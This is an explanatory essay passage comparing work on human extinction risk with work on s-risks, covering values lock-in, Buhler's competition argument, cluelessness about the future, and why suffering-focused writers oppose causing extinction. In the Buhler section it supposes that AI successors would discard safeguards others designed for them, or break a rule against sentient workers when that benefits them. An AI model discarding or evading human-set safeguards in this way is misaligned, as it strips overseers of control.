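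Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think it is easier to prevent a particular disaster this century than to change what people will value in millions of years. A campaign to make people care about animals may succeed now, but its effects may disappear within a few generations. The case for working on values is stronger if advanced AI soon lets people make their values permanent, because persuading people before then could affect everything that follows, and doing so later might change nothing.

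MacAskill suggests preventing a small group from seizing power, making AI systems obedient but also giving them good, reflective values, and improving decisions about space and the rights of digital beings. These projects could also reduce suffering. Anthis, of the Sentience Institute, also wants to move some resources from preventing extinction to improving the quality of the future, and in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* he gives widening the moral circle and studying digital minds as examples.

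Much of the 72-point gain consists of happiness and other good things that would otherwise be missing, so the gain matters far less on a suffering-focused view. The comparison also changes if survivors would make things worse on balance. If Flourishing were −5 per cent, removing a 20 per cent risk to survival would lower the expected value of the future by 1 percentage point. MacAskill mostly considers how to improve futures that are already good. He suspects that this work deserves higher priority than work on s-risks, but says he is far from certain. Part of his reasoning is that he expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones.

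### Buhler's case for working on s-risks now

Buhler argues that people today have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks, because competition for space favours those who care little about suffering. If he is right, the people and AI systems who control the most resources may make little effort to prevent suffering, and few others may ever want to do so. But they will still want to create things they value, such as pleasure, so people today can leave much of that work to them.

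In a hypothetical example, successors will achieve 90 per cent of the possible creation of happiness but only 10 per cent of the possible prevention of s-risks. If people today can achieve a tenth of what remains in each case, they can add 1 percentage point to the creation of happiness and 9 points to the prevention of s-risks. On a symmetric view, work on s-risks is then better unless a point of happiness is worth more than nine times as much as a point of prevention.

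Successors who don't care about suffering have little reason to keep safeguards that others designed for them, especially if the safeguards slow them down. This is a problem for work on s-risks, which is useful only if its effects last. Buhler suggests designing protection against near misses to use so few resources that ambitious AI systems would adopt it anyway. An AI that wants to create pleasure would have its own reason to keep this protection, because it gains nothing from making suffering minds by mistake. A rule against using sentient workers would be harder to preserve, since an AI might benefit from breaking it.

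The argument also depends on how strongly competition selects against concern for suffering, which Buhler is very uncertain about. But there are other reasons to expect neglect. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen notes that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for digital minds, because people might see them, too, mainly as tools. Someone who doubts Buhler's argument about competition could therefore still accept his conclusion about s-risks.

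Buhler also thinks that if competition shapes the most expansive civilisations the same way everywhere, human and alien ones may end up with similar values. Preventing human extinction would then do less good than Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect, since they assume humans would treat other beings better than aliens would.

### If nobody can tell whether the future will be good

All these comparisons assume that we know something about the future. *Axiological Cluelessness* considers the possibility that we know nothing about its value on balance. Arguments for preventing extinction often assume that, over a period of 100 million to 10 billion years, people's lives will be good on average. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' predictions about politics and economics were little better than chance when they looked more than about five years ahead. The philosopher Karl Popper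 argued that history depends heavily on discoveries, which nobody can predict because anyone who could would already know them.

If we know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad, then for every good future there is an equally likely bad one, and the expected value of the distant future is zero. Preventing extinction would still save the people alive today. An earlier analysis of a 250-billion-dollar programme against pandemics assumed that extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ years of life. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive and assume each would live 50 more years, the loss is 4 × 10¹¹ years. Each year of life saved then costs 25,000 times as much as in the original analysis, and on five of the six estimates in the paper, the best global health charities do more good than the programme for the same money.

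Even if people knew nothing about the distant future, preventing s-risks would still be enormously important. Avoiding extinction preserves both good and bad futures, so the effects cancel out, whereas preventing an s-risk removes only a bad future. But people might not know which actions make s-risks less likely either. MacAskill reports that many people in the field have concluded that they are clueless because useful work on s-risks is hard to find.

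Even a slight reason to expect a good future restores the case for preventing extinction. According to the paper, a 50.1 per cent chance that the future is good on balance would be enough for the pandemic programme to compete with the best charities. If the average good future is worth 5 × 10¹⁵ years of good life and the average bad one is equally bad, the expected value is (0.501 − 0.499) × 5 × 10¹⁵, or 10¹³ years, which is 25 times the benefit to people alive today.

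By the same arithmetic, though, a 49.9 per cent chance of a good future gives an expected loss of 10¹³ years, and saving humanity would be a serious mistake. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in the estimate reverses the recommendation, and nobody can judge the distant future that precisely. People this uncertain have a reason to prefer work that does good whether or not survival is good on balance. Efforts to keep the peace between powerful states, for example, help people alive today and may also lead to more careful decisions about AI.

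### Why suffering-focused writers reject raising the risk of extinction

Even if humanity's survival would add to suffering, people with suffering-focused views have reasons not to try to cause extinction. DiGiovanni, who argues that preventing extinction may not be worthwhile on such views, firmly opposes any attempt to cause it. Most people care a great deal about humanity's survival, and DiGiovanni thinks altruists should cooperate with people whose values differ from theirs. Nobody would make the bargain Tomasik proposes with a group that was trying to kill them, and violence would discredit everyone else who works to reduce suffering.

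The view itself might also be mistaken. Suppose someone thinks survival has an 80 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 20 per cent chance of doing 500 units of good. Survival then has an expected value of 20 units, even though they think it will probably do harm. Many moral views also forbid killing people however good the consequences might be, and extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

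An attempt to cause human extinction would be much more likely to cause a catastrophe that humanity survived than to succeed. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that a large pandemic or nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction. The survivors might be crueller and less cooperative, and might race to build advanced AI with less care. Their descendants could still settle space, and might cause more suffering there than a civilisation that had avoided the catastrophe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing such catastrophes adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction. Christiano is less worried about lasting damage and thinks a civilisation that rebuilt successfully would recover most of its potential to do good.

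Even complete human extinction might not reduce suffering, because wild animals would probably survive and nobody would be left to help them. Pearce points out that only humans or their successors could end cruelty in the rest of the living world, and he sees no ethical benefit in contemplating the destruction of civilisation.

Choosing not to work on extinction risk is very different from trying to increase it. Tomasik has become less hopeful that reducing extinction risks other than those from advanced AI would reduce suffering, so he no longer supports such efforts. He recommends projects that more clearly reduce suffering. DiGiovanni thinks people with different moral views could agree on several such projects, including work to prevent s-risks and catastrophes that would damage global cooperation.
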